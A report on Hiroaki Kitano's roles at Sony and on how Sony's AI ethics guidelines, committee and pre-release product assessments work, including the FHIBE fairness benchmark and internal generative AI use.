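# Hiroaki Kitano as Sony Group's Chief Technology Officer and Sony's Approach to AI Ethics

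## Kitano's posts at Sony and the start of its AI ethics programme

Hiroaki Kitano is a Japanese researcher in artificial intelligence and systems biology. He was Chief Technology Officer (CTO) of Sony Group, the Tokyo electronics and entertainment company, from April 2022 to March 2025, and has been its Chief Technology Fellow since then. In September 2018, Sony adopted the Sony Group AI Ethics Guidelines for its own AI, and it later added a committee and a product review to apply them. Companies usually call such work responsible AI, meaning rules and practices intended to keep AI lawful, safe, fair and explainable. Kitano has spoken publicly on the subject under several job titles. Most public information about the programme comes from Sony itself, so it matters who made a given statement and what post they held at the time.

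### Kitano's career

Before he worked on AI ethics, Kitano built AI systems that depended on large amounts of data. As a visiting researcher at Carnegie Mellon University from 1988 to 1994, he developed systems that relied more on large stores of examples than on hand-written rules. He ran them on massively parallel computers, which split a task among many processors. The work won him the Computers and Thought Award of the International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), according to his laboratory's profile of him, Sony CSL's *Hiroaki Kitano*. Generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video after training on large collections of existing work, also depends on large amounts of data and computing power.

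Kitano joined Sony Computer Science Laboratories (Sony CSL), a research company within the Sony group, in 1993 and has been its president and chief executive since 2011. Much of his reputation there comes from his work in systems biology, a field he helped found that applies systems science to living things. He is also the founding president of RoboCup, the robot football competition.

Sony founded a separate company, Sony AI, on 1 April 2020. In a press release of 15 March 2022, Sony AI (2022) said that its first flagship projects were in gaming, imaging and sensing, and gastronomy, and that it also meant to explore other themes, including AI ethics. Kitano was its chief executive when the release came out. Two weeks later he became CTO of the whole group, first as Senior Executive Vice President and then, from April 2024, as Executive Deputy President.

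Kitano was Sony's CTO only from April 2022 to March 2025, so the correct title for him in a quotation depends on its date. He was head of Sony CSL when he spoke on AI ethics in 2018, and he made some later statements while chief executive of Sony AI. His interview with the consultancy BCG at Davos in 2024, on generative AI and responsible AI, dates from his time as CTO. The OECD's profile, *Hiroaki Kitano*, is out of date and still lists him as CTO.

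Outside Sony, Kitano belongs to the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures, and Singapore's government reappointed him to its Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data for 2022 to 2025. Sony CSL lists him as a member of the Japanese government's AI Strategy Council and Japan's AI Safety Institute, while the World Economic Forum's *Hiroaki Kitano* lists him as an adviser to both.

### Who holds the technology brief now

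Sony no longer lists a CTO. On 28 January 2025 it announced a new management structure, effective 1 April, in which Hiroki Totoki succeeded Kenichiro Yoshida as chief executive and Kitano became Chief Technology Fellow (Sony, 2025). The Chief Digital Officer, Tsuyoshi Kodera, is in charge of R&D, technology strategy, information security and quality management. The announcement lists the Chief Officers' responsibilities but gives only a title for Kitano. This suggests that he is a senior adviser more than a manager.

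Kodera still had that responsibility in June 2026, according to Sony's *有価証券報告書*, the annual securities report that Japanese law requires. The report does not list Kitano among Sony's five corporate executive officers. Kodera has also succeeded Kitano as head of Sony Research, a subsidiary that Kitano led when Sony set it up in 2023. Its home page, *Pioneering the Future of Creation*, lists Kodera as president. Kitano remains a fellow. Nature Japan's press release of 19 November 2026, *【お知らせ】次世代の女性研究者を支援する「2027 Sony Women in Technology Award with Nature」のファイナリストを発表*, gives him that title as a judge of a prize that Sony and the journal *Nature* run for women researchers.

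Sony made the AI ethics assessment for its electronics part of its quality management system, the documented procedures that a manufacturer must follow before a product ships. Kodera's brief therefore includes part of the process that checks Sony's AI. Toshimoto Mitomo, the Chief Strategy Officer, is responsible for legal affairs, compliance, privacy, intellectual property and sustainability. The 2025 announcement did not explicitly assign AI ethics to anyone.

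### Sony's businesses and their conflicting interests

Sony has five main business segments. The table gives their results in billions of yen for the fiscal year that ended in March 2026, from Sony's *Q2 FY2026 Consolidated Financial Results* (2026).

| Segment | Main business | Sales | Operating income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game & Network Services | PlayStation consoles, games, online services | 4,685.7 | 463.3 |
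| Music | Recordings, music publishing, anime | 2,120.1 | 447.0 |
| Pictures | Films, television, streaming | 1,499.3 | 104.9 |
| Entertainment, Technology & Services | Cameras, headphones, televisions, smartphones | 2,260.5 | 158.6 |
| Imaging & Sensing Solutions | Image sensors | 2,151.5 | 357.3 |

Games, music and film brought in about two thirds of the combined operating income of Sony's segments. Measured by profit, Sony is mainly an entertainment company that also makes electronics and chips, and this shapes what it wants from AI and AI law.

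Sony develops and sells AI products and wants to bring them to market quickly. Sony AI built Gran Turismo Sophy, an AI racing driver that was fully released in a PlayStation game in November 2023. In its 2026 annual report, Sony calls investment in AI and other technology that joins its hardware, content and software indispensable to growth. It also lists AI regulation as a business risk. Because Sony develops and uses AI, it expects that new rules in Europe and elsewhere could raise its compliance costs. It also warns investors that changes in the law in general can delay a product or keep it off the market.

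Sony's game studios also use AI tools to automate repetitive work in programming, quality assurance, 3D modelling and animation. In a trial with the Japanese games and toy company Bandai Namco that included generative AI, Sony found that video production became much faster and output per person rose, though its summary gives no figures. Taichi Hirano (2025), a senior architect at Sony, described a platform with guardrails that is intended to let every employee in the group use generative AI. A company that uses AI in these ways wants capable models at a low price, with few limits on their use.

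Sony's third interest is as a copyright owner. In its annual report, Sony warns that the spread of AI, including generative AI, makes it harder to protect its works from illegal copying and imitation. It also warns that streaming services may use generative AI to produce more of their own content and then need less of Sony's. Sony has a lot of money at stake because it keeps buying music rights, including the catalogues of Pink Floyd and Queen.

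These interests conflict most directly over training data. If a law required AI developers to get permission and pay before training a model on someone's recordings, Sony Music would gain a new source of income and a veto over uses it disliked. Sony AI would face higher costs for models trained on other people's work, as would outside suppliers whose tools Sony's studios might want. A broad exemption for training would have the opposite effects. Sony describes both sides of the problem in its annual report, where it also warns that others claim, and may continue to claim, that its products infringe their intellectual property.

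Sometimes the three roles do not conflict. Sony has worked since 2013 on sound separation with deep learning, which extracts single voices or instruments from a finished recording. Sony (2026) reported on its corporate blog that engineers had used it on the original masters of *Lawrence of Arabia* and *Gandhi*, films from the catalogue of its own Columbia Pictures, to remix them in spatial audio. Here Sony built the tool, used it and controlled the films. But the technique also works on recordings that Sony does not own, and a clean vocal track is as useful for copying a singer's voice as for restoration.

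When Sony issued its 2018 guidelines, it also had a finance business, which included a life insurer, a non-life insurer and a bank. AI in finance raises a different concern from copyright, which is whether automated decisions about customers' loans or premiums are fair. On 1 October 2025, Sony spun off most of Sony Financial Group and cut its stake to 16.40 percent, so the finance companies are no longer consolidated subsidiaries.

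At a strategy meeting in May 2026, Totoki called AI one of the most important themes for every Sony business and said that it would not replace artists and creators. Sony has good commercial reasons to say this, since its music and film companies have to compete for the same artists that AI might displace. Totoki was stating an intention for the whole group while its studios were automating some of the work of animators and modellers. The annual report's account of the meeting gives no target or limit that an outsider could use to check whether Sony is keeping to that intention.

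### How the programme began, and who ran it

Sony's first formal step was to join the Partnership on AI in 2017. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft had launched this non-profit organisation the year before to work out good practice with academics and civil society groups. Sony (2022), in slides from its sustainability department, describes itself as the first Japanese company to take part. Membership let Sony contribute to these discussions but did not subject its products to outside inspection, because the Partnership is not a regulator.

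The guidelines followed in 2018. In 2019 Sony set up the AI Ethics Committee, which considers in advance whether uses of AI fit the guidelines. In 2021 it set up the AI Ethics Office, which serves as the committee's secretariat. The slides include the guidelines and the committee in a chronology of Sony's work on human rights, which goes back to a Human Rights Office in 1987 and also covers codes of conduct for suppliers. In 2020 Sony assessed its effects on human rights with BSR, a non-profit that advises companies on sustainability. AI, the supply chain and diversity were among the priority areas identified.

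That emphasis has since shifted a little. The June 2026 annual report still lists the guidelines as in operation, under human rights. But during the preceding fiscal year Sony replaced its priority areas, which had included the responsible development and use of technology. The new areas are the rights and safety of people who use Sony's products, content and services, the health of the people behind its creative work, and fair conditions for workers in the supply chain. Technology no longer has its own priority area, though AI can come up under any of these.

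The chief executive had ultimate formal responsibility for this work. According to Sony's 2026 description of its governance, the board leaves most decisions about running the group to the chief executive, who delegates some of that authority to other senior officers. Kazuo Hirai was chief executive when Sony joined the Partnership on AI. Yoshida took over in April 2018, five months before the guidelines appeared, and stayed until the end of March 2025. Totoki has held the post since.

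Alice Xiang, Sony's global head of AI ethics, had day-to-day charge of the work. Sony AI (2025) wrote in January 2025 that she oversees AI ethics governance across all of Sony's business units, including setting up governance frameworks and developing policies. She was also Sony AI's lead research scientist for ethics, with research on consent in data collection, measures of fairness and ways to reduce bias. Her dual role brings technical knowledge into the rule-making, but it also means that both the policy work and the research depend on one employer.

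The sources appear to conflict on when ethics research became a main project at Sony AI. The 2025 post says that ethics had been at the heart of the company from the start and dates the ethics "flagship" to 2021. However, the March 2022 press release named only the three original flagships and listed ethics among the exploratory themes, though it may have reused an old company description. Either way, 2021 is a safer date than 2020 for a full ethics research programme.

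Kitano's own part is harder to establish. He was chief executive of Sony AI when its ethics research took shape, and CTO for three years of Xiang's governance work. He probably had some influence over them, but this is inferred from his job titles. Sony's slides name no individual behind the Partnership membership, the guidelines or the committee. Sony CSL's profile of him mentions his appearance at the Venice Biennale but no role in any of these. Sony AI's retrospective on its ethics work, published while he was still CTO, names Xiang and several of her colleagues but not him. On this evidence, he was a senior executive who spoke about AI ethics and worked close to the people who built the programme, and it would be wrong to call him its founder or head.

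As CTO, Kitano was also responsible for advancing Sony's use of AI, a role in tension with its ethics programme. Sony (2023) announced on 3 April 2023 that he would lead Sony Research, which was to do what the company called disruptive research in sensing, AI and digital virtual spaces. He said in the announcement that Sony needed technologies to speed up its "transformation into an AI and data-driven company".

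## What Sony's AI Ethics Guidelines require

The Sony Group AI Ethics Guidelines, published in September 2018, filled two pages of Sony's Sustainability Report, according to Science & Technology Office Tokyo's *Sony sets out AI ethical guidelines*. They have a preamble, seven principles, and sections on scope, definitions and revision. Google and Microsoft had already issued their own AI principles. Kitano, speaking as head of Sony CSL, said that Sony had "to show a clear standpoint on the technology".

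Sony sets itself two aims in the opening sentence of its guidelines, which the OECD reproduces in *Sony Group AI Ethics Guidelines*, an entry in its catalogue of AI tools. The aims are dialogue with stakeholders, the people Sony's business affects, and "the proper utilization and research and development of AI". Sony therefore wrote the guidelines to promote AI as well as to restrain it. In slides from around 2022, Sony's AI Ethics Office lists competitive advantage through responsible AI among its goals, along with assessing and reducing risk.

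### Scope, sources and revisions

The guidelines apply to every Sony officer and employee who uses or researches AI. Science & Technology Office Tokyo put that number at about 2,000 in 2018. An article on Sony's human rights work published by Keidanren (2022), Japan's main business federation, put the group's whole workforce at about 110,000. The company-wide generative AI platform that Hirano described offers more than 130 language and text-to-image models, so the guidelines now apply to many more people than at first.

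Keidanren's article places the guidelines under the Sony Group Code of Conduct, which Sony adopted in 2003 for all employees. Because the guidelines are company policy, their enforcement depends on Sony. When they came out, Science & Technology Office Tokyo reported that Sony would not let a development proceed unless it complied with them.

In slides from 2021, Sony names four outside codes that it consulted. A comparison table by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *AIガイドライン比較表* gives their dates:

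- the tenets of the Partnership on AI (September 2016)
- the Asilomar AI Principles, from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit (February 2017)
- the ethical guidelines of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (February 2017)
- the ministry's own draft guidelines for AI research and development, written for international discussion (July 2017)

All four predate the chatbots and image generators that Sony's staff now use. None of Sony's seven headings mentions consent or payment for creative work used in training data, an issue that has since become pressing for its music and film companies.

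Sony updated the guidelines in March 2019 to match its new statement of corporate purpose and values. No other revision appears in the AI Ethics Office's later slides. The same seven principles appeared in February 2026 in *会員企業によるAI倫理に関する取組*, a survey of AI ethics policies by JEITA, the Japanese electronics industry association. But the survey's entry on Sony cites a 2021 report, so it is weak evidence that the detailed wording is unchanged. Sony seems to have dealt with generative AI through separate rules. Hirano wrote that the platform's team worked with the security, privacy, legal and AI ethics departments on rules and guidelines for its use.

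### The seven principles

The English names in the table come from an earlier edition of the industry survey, JEITA (2022). The right-hand column is based on the 2021 slides, where Sony listed what an assessor should check under each principle. Sony phrased only the first item as a question and wrote the rest as brief notes.

| Principle | What an assessor should ask |
|---|---|
| Supporting Creative Life Styles and Building a Better Society | Is the purpose one that society would accept? |
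| Stakeholder Engagement | Has Sony shared the possible losses as well as the benefits? Is it accountable? |
| Provision of Trusted Products and Services | Are there safeguards against recognition errors, misuse and abuse? Could the product cause physical, mental or property damage? Does the system have security weaknesses? |
| Privacy Protection | Does the product protect personal information? Could someone extract data from the model? |
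| Respect for Fairness | Is the system biased with respect to sensitive attributes? Does it take diverse stakeholders into account? |
| Pursuit of Transparency | Has the team described the data and the model? Can it give the grounds for a decision? |
| The Evolution of AI and Ongoing Education | Is Sony developing the technology and its uses, and training people to build and use AI? |

Some of these questions demand much more than others. An engineer can test a product for security weaknesses, but whether society would accept its purpose is a matter of judgement, and the slides give no method for deciding. The seventh principle is a goal for the company, and it is hard to see how a single camera or game could fail it.

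The slides also list techniques. For the first three principles, Sony adds two kinds of tool to its ordinary quality and safety work. One is explanation methods, which help engineers find out why a model gave a particular answer:

- Grad-CAM highlights the parts of a picture that most affected a neural network's output.
- LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results to show which features mattered.
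- Influence methods estimate which training examples did most to produce an answer.

The other kind is security testing with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly, often invisibly to a person, so that the model makes a mistake. Some of these tools suit models Sony builds better than models it rents. Grad-CAM, for example, needs access to a network's internal calculations, which suppliers of closed models do not usually give their customers.

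For privacy, Sony lists differential privacy, a way of adding random noise to a calculation so that its results reveal little about any one person. A method *M* has this property at level ε if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's data, and for any set of possible results *S*:

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

When ε is close to zero, every result is almost equally likely with or without that person's data. A smaller ε gives more privacy but usually reduces accuracy. The slides set no value for ε, so they don't specify how much protection a product must offer. They also list inversion attacks, in which an outsider uses a model's outputs to reconstruct data it was trained on, such as a face. Another version of the slides, by Masahiro Fujita in *Sony Group AI Ethics Activity*, lists leaks and attacks by AI instead of data extraction. Fujita was a senior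 researcher in the office that then ran the programme.

Transparency relies on the same explanation methods and on documentation. A model card describes a model and how well it performs, a data card records where the data came from and how it is distributed, and a transparency note covers the conditions of use and the errors to expect.

In the most demanding part of the slides, Sony links these documents to accountability. Before release, the company should explain a product's value and risks to stakeholders until they are satisfied. After an incident, it should find the cause, establish who was responsible, explain what happened and, if necessary, apologise and pay compensation. Engineers therefore have to keep logs and enough information to reproduce a failure. The slides describe this as a system Sony planned to build, so they are evidence only of what it intended in 2021.

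The tools for education are a check sheet and worked examples of assessments. Fairness is the only principle with no named tool. Its entry mentions only building databases and methods for checking fairness. Sony AI published such a database four years later.

### Checking for bias with FHIBE

To test whether a face detector works equally well for everyone, a developer needs pictures of many kinds of people and reliable information about who they are. Researchers have mostly taken such pictures from the web without asking, then guessed each person's race and gender. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) compared 27 datasets that others had used for fairness tests. Only four mentioned consent, and the creators of seven well-known ones had withdrawn them. In Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE*, Alice Xiang, by then Global Head of AI Governance,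 said that the shortage of suitable datasets makes even a first check for bias difficult. The post adds that some developers decide not to check at all.

Sony AI developed the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. *Nature* published the FHIBE paper on 5 November 2025. Kitano is one of its 25 authors, all from Sony AI.

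People recruited by three data vendors submitted pictures of themselves taken between 2011 and 2024. They signed consent forms designed to meet European data protection law. The forms explained how Sony AI would use and disclose their data, including biometric data. Participants can withdraw at any time and keep their pay, and Sony AI promises to replace withdrawn images where it can. The vendors had to pay at least the local minimum wage, and the median payment to the people pictured was 12 times that. Sony AI used an image generator to paint over bystanders, number plates and other personal details, and staff then checked every picture by hand.

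Participants reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry. Xiang and colleagues used this information to test existing models on eight tasks, such as detecting a face or checking whether two pictures show the same person. Models tended to do best on people who were aged 18 to 29, had lighter skin or were of Asian ancestry, and worst on people who were over 50, had darker skin or were of African ancestry.

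There were many exceptions. The face detector RetinaFace did best on a group of women of Asian ancestry and worst on a group of men of African ancestry (the dataset records pronouns, not gender). Another detector, MTCNN, did best on a group of women of African ancestry and worst on a group of men of European ancestry. Developers therefore cannot assume that two models have the same biases.

The detailed labels also helped explain some of the gaps. RetinaFace did worse on men partly because bald heads were harder to detect. Face verification was less accurate for women because their hairstyles varied more. This suggests improving how the model handles changes in hairstyle before collecting more pictures of women.

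The most useful result for an assessor is that models detecting whole people in a picture did better on people with darker skin in FHIBE, but better on people with lighter skin in FACET, an older dataset. Xiang and colleagues traced much of this difference to how much of the body was visible. Among FHIBE pictures with most of the body in view, they found no statistically significant difference by skin tone. Two assessors applying the same fairness principle could therefore reach opposite conclusions about one product if they chose different test sets.

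Xiang and colleagues also tested two general-purpose models. CLIP, which matches pictures with text, gave a gender-neutral label to 69 percent of people who use "he" but only 38 percent of people who use "she". BLIP-2, which answers questions about pictures, sometimes answered "prostitute", "drug dealer" or "thief" when asked about a person's job. When asked what crimes someone had committed, it gave toxic answers more often for people of African or Asian ancestry. These models date from 2021 and 2023, so the results don't show how the systems on sale in late 2026 behave.

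FHIBE is small. When the researchers divide people by age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone together, the median group has nine pictures and some groups have one. The people also tend to be close to the camera and in the middle of the frame, which Xiang and colleagues think is probably one reason models did better on FHIBE than on web-scraped pictures for many tasks. A good score could therefore overstate how well a product works in a crowded street. Sony AI's *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (2025) calls the set "demographically balanced", but about 85 percent of it comes from Africa, Asia and Oceania and only 4.4 percent from Europe. This corrects a bias in older datasets but leaves few European pictures to test on.

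Cost is the other problem. Sony AI paid nearly $308,500 for 28,703 pictures, kept about a third of them, and spent about $450,000 more on quality checks, legal work and a data platform. That comes to over $70 per published picture, not counting pay for the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project. This is affordable for a test set, but training a large model takes far more data, and Xiang and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how to collect that much this way.

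FHIBE makes Sony's fairness principle much easier to apply, and publishing the costs was useful to anyone who wants to build a similar benchmark. But the models named in the results come from other developers, so the results don't show whether Sony's own products are fair. A benchmark also doesn't determine how large a gap between groups is too large. In its 2021 slides, Sony tells assessors to check for bias but gives no threshold for rejecting a product.

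### Weapons and other forbidden uses

Google's AI principles of June 2018 listed applications that the company would not pursue, including technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Sony's guidelines, published three months later, did not rule out any specific area. According to Science & Technology Office Tokyo, Kitano responded that Sony had long had a principle of not involving itself in arms development.

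Sony's guidelines do not include a rule forbidding particular uses of AI, although one of the Asilomar principles, which were among Sony's sources, is that the world should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. This omission was not unusual. JEITA's 2026 survey summarises the policies of ten other companies, including Microsoft, Hitachi and Fujitsu, and none of the summaries mentions a forbidden use.

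Kitano may well have described Sony's practice correctly. Sony is mainly an entertainment company and has little need of arms contracts. But an unwritten rule has no defined limits. Sony sells image sensors to other manufacturers. One of them, the IMX500, has AI built into the chip, and outside companies develop applications for it. In a trial in Rome, Sony and its partners used it to find free parking spaces and help keep pedestrians safe. A similar sensor could help track people or guide a weapon. Kitano's remark covers arms that Sony might develop, but it is unclear whether it covers parts that Sony sells to others. An assessor with doubts about such a sale could appeal only to general principles, such as whether society would accept the purpose.

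Google also dropped its written rule in February 2025, when it published new principles without the list of applications it would not pursue. In the announcement, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security.

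So a company can abandon a written rule too. But because Google's list was public, anyone could compare the two versions, see what Google had removed and ask why. If Sony changed its mind about arms, it would not have to change any published text, and outsiders might learn of it only from a product or a contract. If Sony's practice is as settled as Kitano suggested, the company would give up very little by writing it down.

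## How Sony reviews an AI product before release

Sony's AI Ethics Committee is responsible for applying the guidelines to particular cases. According to Sony slides from 2023, the chief executive, then Yoshida, names the committee's chair, who appoints its members. The committee has a steering committee and a group of working-level members, who run working groups with staff from the business units and corporate departments. The chief executive delegates authority downward, and reports go back up. The AI Ethics Office took over as secretariat from an earlier AI Collaboration Office.

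Nikkei Asia's *Sony to review ethics of AI products to avoid social bias* (2020) gives a slightly different account, in which the chief executive picks the members as well as the chair, all from existing staff. In both accounts, the chief executive or someone he chose picks every member. Sony doesn't name the members in its slides or explain how they settle a disagreement.

### From planning to sale

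Sony divides the life of an electronics product into planning, development, mass production and sale. Alongside these stages, it runs checks on legal compliance, privacy, security and human rights, as well as a quality management system. The AI ethics assessment is part of the quality management system and draws on the other checks. For example, privacy staff already check how a product handles personal data, so the assessor can concentrate on problems specific to AI, such as recognition errors.

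The idea of reviewing AI products before release predates Sony's guidelines. Sony traces it to 1999, when it launched the robot dog AIBO and assessed the risks of the dog's recognition technology as part of quality assurance. It used that experience for the 2018 model, which can recognise up to 100 faces.

Engineers already have to follow the quality system, so putting the assessment there means nobody has to persuade them to attend a separate ethics review. Starting at the planning stage also helps, because a team can change its training data or drop a feature more easily before it has built anything. But a quality system is designed to catch defects, and a product without defects can still have a purpose that many people would object to.

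Sony runs a training course for the people in its business units who carry out the assessments. At least some of the reviewers therefore work for the unit that wants to sell the product. The committee is supposed to provide a wider view, but Sony's slides include no rule for when a case must go to it.

Sony's chart of the process ends when the product goes on sale, but Nikkei's *Is that artificial intelligence ethical?* (2020) reported that reviews would continue after launch. This matters for a product like Aibo, which keeps learning through the cloud and may behave differently a year after passing its assessment.

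### The Rome parking trial as an example

Sony used the IMX500 image sensor as a pilot case while designing the assessment. It had set up a joint laboratory with Microsoft, where the two companies and outside developers worked on AI for the sensor. Sony and Microsoft were also building a management structure and an assessment process for it together.

Sony and its partners hoped that the Rome parking trial would reduce traffic and air pollution. Sony describes the trial in its slides but not any ethics assessment of it. The following steps are therefore an illustration of how its published method could apply:

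- **Planning:** The team states the purpose and asks whether residents would accept cameras for it. It also decides what information leaves the sensor. A message that a parking space is free carries far less risk than a picture showing faces and number plates.
- **Development:** The data card shows whether the training pictures include rain, darkness and crowded streets. The model card gives separate error rates for cars and pedestrians, since missing a pedestrian is much worse than missing a free space. The team also checks whether the system detects children, wheelchair users and people with darker skin equally well.
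- **Mass production:** The transparency note tells the city where to mount the sensor and in what light and weather the test results hold. Engineers settle which version of the model will ship and what its logs will record.
- **Sale:** If the system fails to detect a pedestrian and someone is hurt, investigators use the logs to reproduce the failure. Sony then has to account for it and, if necessary, pay compensation.

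Two of Sony's principles can conflict when a team decides what the logs should store. Storing every picture would make a failure easier to investigate but would also create a record of people's movements that the city does not need for parking. The team could compromise by keeping only the few seconds around each error, but it would then have no pictures of errors the system did not detect.

A sensor is also harder to assess than a finished product. Outside companies write the applications, so Sony may approve the chip before it knows what every application will do. An assessment of the parking application would be little help in assessing a later one that follows individual shoppers. Sony could address this through contract terms or by reviewing each application, but its slides do not specify either.

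### How many products, and in which businesses

In 2019, Sony adopted a policy of assessing all its AI-related products. It started with electronics in 2021 and carried out more than 100 assessments in 2022. The process was therefore in regular use, but the count isn't enough to judge how strict it was, because Sony doesn't say how many AI products it has or how many passed, needed changes or failed.

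That figure is now four years old. A newer one might be in Sony's annual sustainability report, where the company publishes non-financial information on subjects such as human rights, according to its *Corporate Report 2025* (2025).

It is unclear how far the process has spread beyond electronics. Around 2021, Sony called electronics the first step and planned to extend the assessment to finance and entertainment. It described the plan in almost the same words in 2023, which suggests it had made little progress. The finance businesses have since mostly left the group. Sony AI says Xiang's brief covers every business unit, so games, music and film come under her policies. A count of assessments in those businesses would be stronger evidence that the process has reached them.

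The gap matters because the entertainment companies use a lot of AI. Sony Pictures has invested more than $50 million in AI for uses including production planning, data analysis and 3D conversion, according to Wccftech's *Sony Becomes Biggest Publisher to Openly Embrace AI in Game Development*. GamesBeat's *Sony’s CEO on building a virtuous entertainment cycle* reported that Totoki said the games, music and film businesses take different stances on AI. A process written for cameras would also need changes before a film studio could use it, because a film has no mass production stage and many of the AI tools used to make it never reach the customer.

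Human rights reviews may cover some of the same issues. In the fiscal year that ended in March 2026, Sony adopted group-wide rules for human rights due diligence, which means finding and reducing the harm its business does to people. The rules set out each business segment's duties, and the segments began setting up their own arrangements. An AI tool that threatened performers' rights could come up in such a review, though Sony's summary of the rules does not mention AI.

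Sony also ties part of each segment's performance rating to sustainability targets. The examples it gives for that year include online safety, energy use and packaging. None is about AI ethics, so there is no sign that a business unit's rating falls if the unit neglects its ethics assessments.

### Staff use of generative AI

Product assessments don't cover employees' everyday use of AI, such as asking a chatbot to translate a contract. For this, Sony relies on Enterprise LLM, a company-wide chat platform whose rules the AI ethics department helped write. Hirano and Oba (2025) wrote in *Efforts of Sony Group concerning Democratization of Generative AI* that Sony began deploying it in full in August 2023. Two years later, 210 group companies were using it, and it handled more than 130,000 requests a day. People mostly used it for reports and emails, translation, programming, summaries and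 brainstorming.

The number of users is less clear. Hirano and Oba first report 50,000 active users, but later report 50,000 registered users and 8,000 monthly active users. The lower figure is probably the better measure of regular use.

Sony uses AI to sort employees' prompts by type, which shows managers what people are using the system for without identifying them. This could reveal that staff in general have started using it for something risky, but it would be less useful for finding one person who had pasted in an unreleased script.

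Departments can also build their own tools on the platform. More than 300 had run trials by August 2025. Of the trials, 136 were complete and 51 had led to tools in business use. Hirano and Oba describe training events and technical consultations, but they do not mention an AI ethics assessment before a tool goes into use. Some internal tools would need one as much as a product like a camera does. For example, a tool that ranked job applicants could discriminate against some of them.

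In its corporate report, quoted in 80 Level's *Sony appoints AI as its partner in creativity to boost positive transformation*, Sony says it wants employees to be "wise, proactive users of AI" and is addressing copyright, privacy and ethical risks. But the three measures of success that Hirano and Oba give for the awareness programme are monthly users, registered users and enquiries to the support team. These figures go up when people use more AI, but they don't measure whether people use it wisely.

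Sony plans next to give its staff AI agents, which can carry out a series of steps without constant supervision. Hirano and Oba list accountability for agents' actions among the unsolved problems. Until Sony solves this problem, it will have difficulty keeping its commitment to establish who was responsible after an incident.

### Whether the committee can stop a product

Nikkei reported in December 2020 that the committee would be able to halt development of a product with ethical problems, even at a late stage, and that Sony could recall products it had already sold. In 2023 Sony described the committee more modestly, saying it provides "necessary recommendations and support".

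The two accounts may be compatible. According to Nikkei Asia, the committee examines whether a product complies, and the company improves or halts the product. Because the assessment is part of the quality system, a product that failed it would probably not ship. Most likely, the committee advises and senior managers can refuse to release the product. It is less clear what happens if the head of a profitable division rejects the committee's advice. The chief executive could presumably overrule either side, but Sony does not describe an appeal or a final decision in its slides.

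Neither Sony's slides nor the press reports on the programme name a product that the committee stopped or changed. Such a case would be better evidence than an organisation chart. Asked about this in an interview for Vanian's (2021) *Fortune* article, *Sony believes this is key for its A.I. future*, Xiang said she did not want to have to "point a finger at someone" and call a product unethical in public. Sony was still debating how much of its internal work to share.

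Other companies have been more open about AI projects they rejected or restricted. Google's cloud unit turned down a financial firm that wanted to use AI in lending decisions, because the system might repeat biases about race and gender. IBM rejected a client's request for an advanced facial recognition system, and Microsoft restricted software that imitates voices. The companies' AI ethics chiefs described such decisions in interviews for Insurance Journal's *How Big Tech Ethics Panels Are Putting Brakes on AI* (2021). The article did not name Google's client, so a company can disclose a refusal without embarrassing the client.

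Sony's assessments may well have had effects that nobody outside the company can see. If a model performs poorly for one group of people, an engineer might retrain it, and the product would then pass. Sony could show such effects by publishing the number of assessments that led to changes, without naming the products. That would also answer Xiang's objection.

There is no sign of an outside audit either. In March 2026, Sony (2026) announced that it had been named one of the World's Most Ethical Companies for the eighth time. Ethisphere, which gives the award, looks at leadership, integrity and compliance practices across the company. The award provides some information about Sony's general compliance programme but very little about whether its AI assessments work.

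### Can a company review itself?

Critics of in-house ethics teams argue that employees cannot judge their employer's products freely. Vanian gave two examples. Google ousted the AI researcher Timnit Gebru after she wrote a paper on racial bias and energy use in large language models. Critics also accused Facebook of steering its ethics team away from misinformation because that work might slow the company's growth.

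Sony's arrangement has the same weakness. The chief executive appoints the committee's chair and is also responsible for profits. The AI Ethics Office says its work aims "to accelerate and promote AI development and utilization", so a reviewer who often delayed products would be working against that aim.

Xiang replied that Sony had started early and voluntarily, without a scandal to force it, because it would need ethical products to compete in the long term. This argument is reasonable where harm also reduces sales, since a camera that focuses badly on darker faces will lose customers. It is weaker when the people at risk are not the customers, like the pedestrians in Rome, who did not buy the sensor and cannot choose another brand.

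Xiang made a better case for internal reviewers when she joined the company. In Sony AI's *Launching our AI Ethics Research Flagship* (2021), she wrote that no simple checklist could cover every ethical concern and no set of tests could certify a system as completely ethical, partly because some common measures of fairness are mathematically incompatible. Researchers therefore need to work closely with product teams.

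Suppose a tool screens mortgage applications, a service that Sony once listed under its finance business. It assesses two groups of 1,000 applicants, and 200 people in group A and 100 in group B would fail to repay. The tool catches 80 percent of them in each group, and half of the people it flags in each group would fail to repay. By those two measures, it treats the groups equally. But it wrongly flags 160 of the 800 reliable applicants in group A, or 20 percent, and 80 of the 900 in group B, or about 9 percent. When repayment rates differ, an imperfect tool like this can't equalise all three figures, so someone has to choose which matters most.

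Insiders know the product and its data well enough to make that choice carefully, but they also have a reason to choose the measure on which the product looks best. Xiang's argument is a reason to have reviewers inside the company, but it isn't a reason to do without outside checks on their work. Outside auditors examine companies' accounts even though companies prepare those accounts themselves.

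Employees who think a review went wrong can also turn to Sony's several confidential reporting channels. Staff and others can use these to report suspected breaches of the law or Sony's internal rules, probably including the AI guidelines, and Sony forbids retaliation against people who do. The channels help only if someone knows about the problem and is willing to report it.

Panasonic, another Japanese electronics group, also reviews itself. According to Panasonic's *AI Ethics* (2026), its chief technology officer set up the AI Ethics Committee and also heads AI operations, so one person is responsible for both promoting and controlling AI. Sony's chief executive at least has wider responsibilities. Panasonic explains more clearly than Sony how it handles difficult cases. Its operating companies report risks through a group-wide system, and the committee sets up a review team for risks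 it considers high. For the most serious, it proposes countermeasures and works with the operating company to carry them out. Panasonic does not say that the committee can cancel a project, and it does not publish the number of reviews or refusals.

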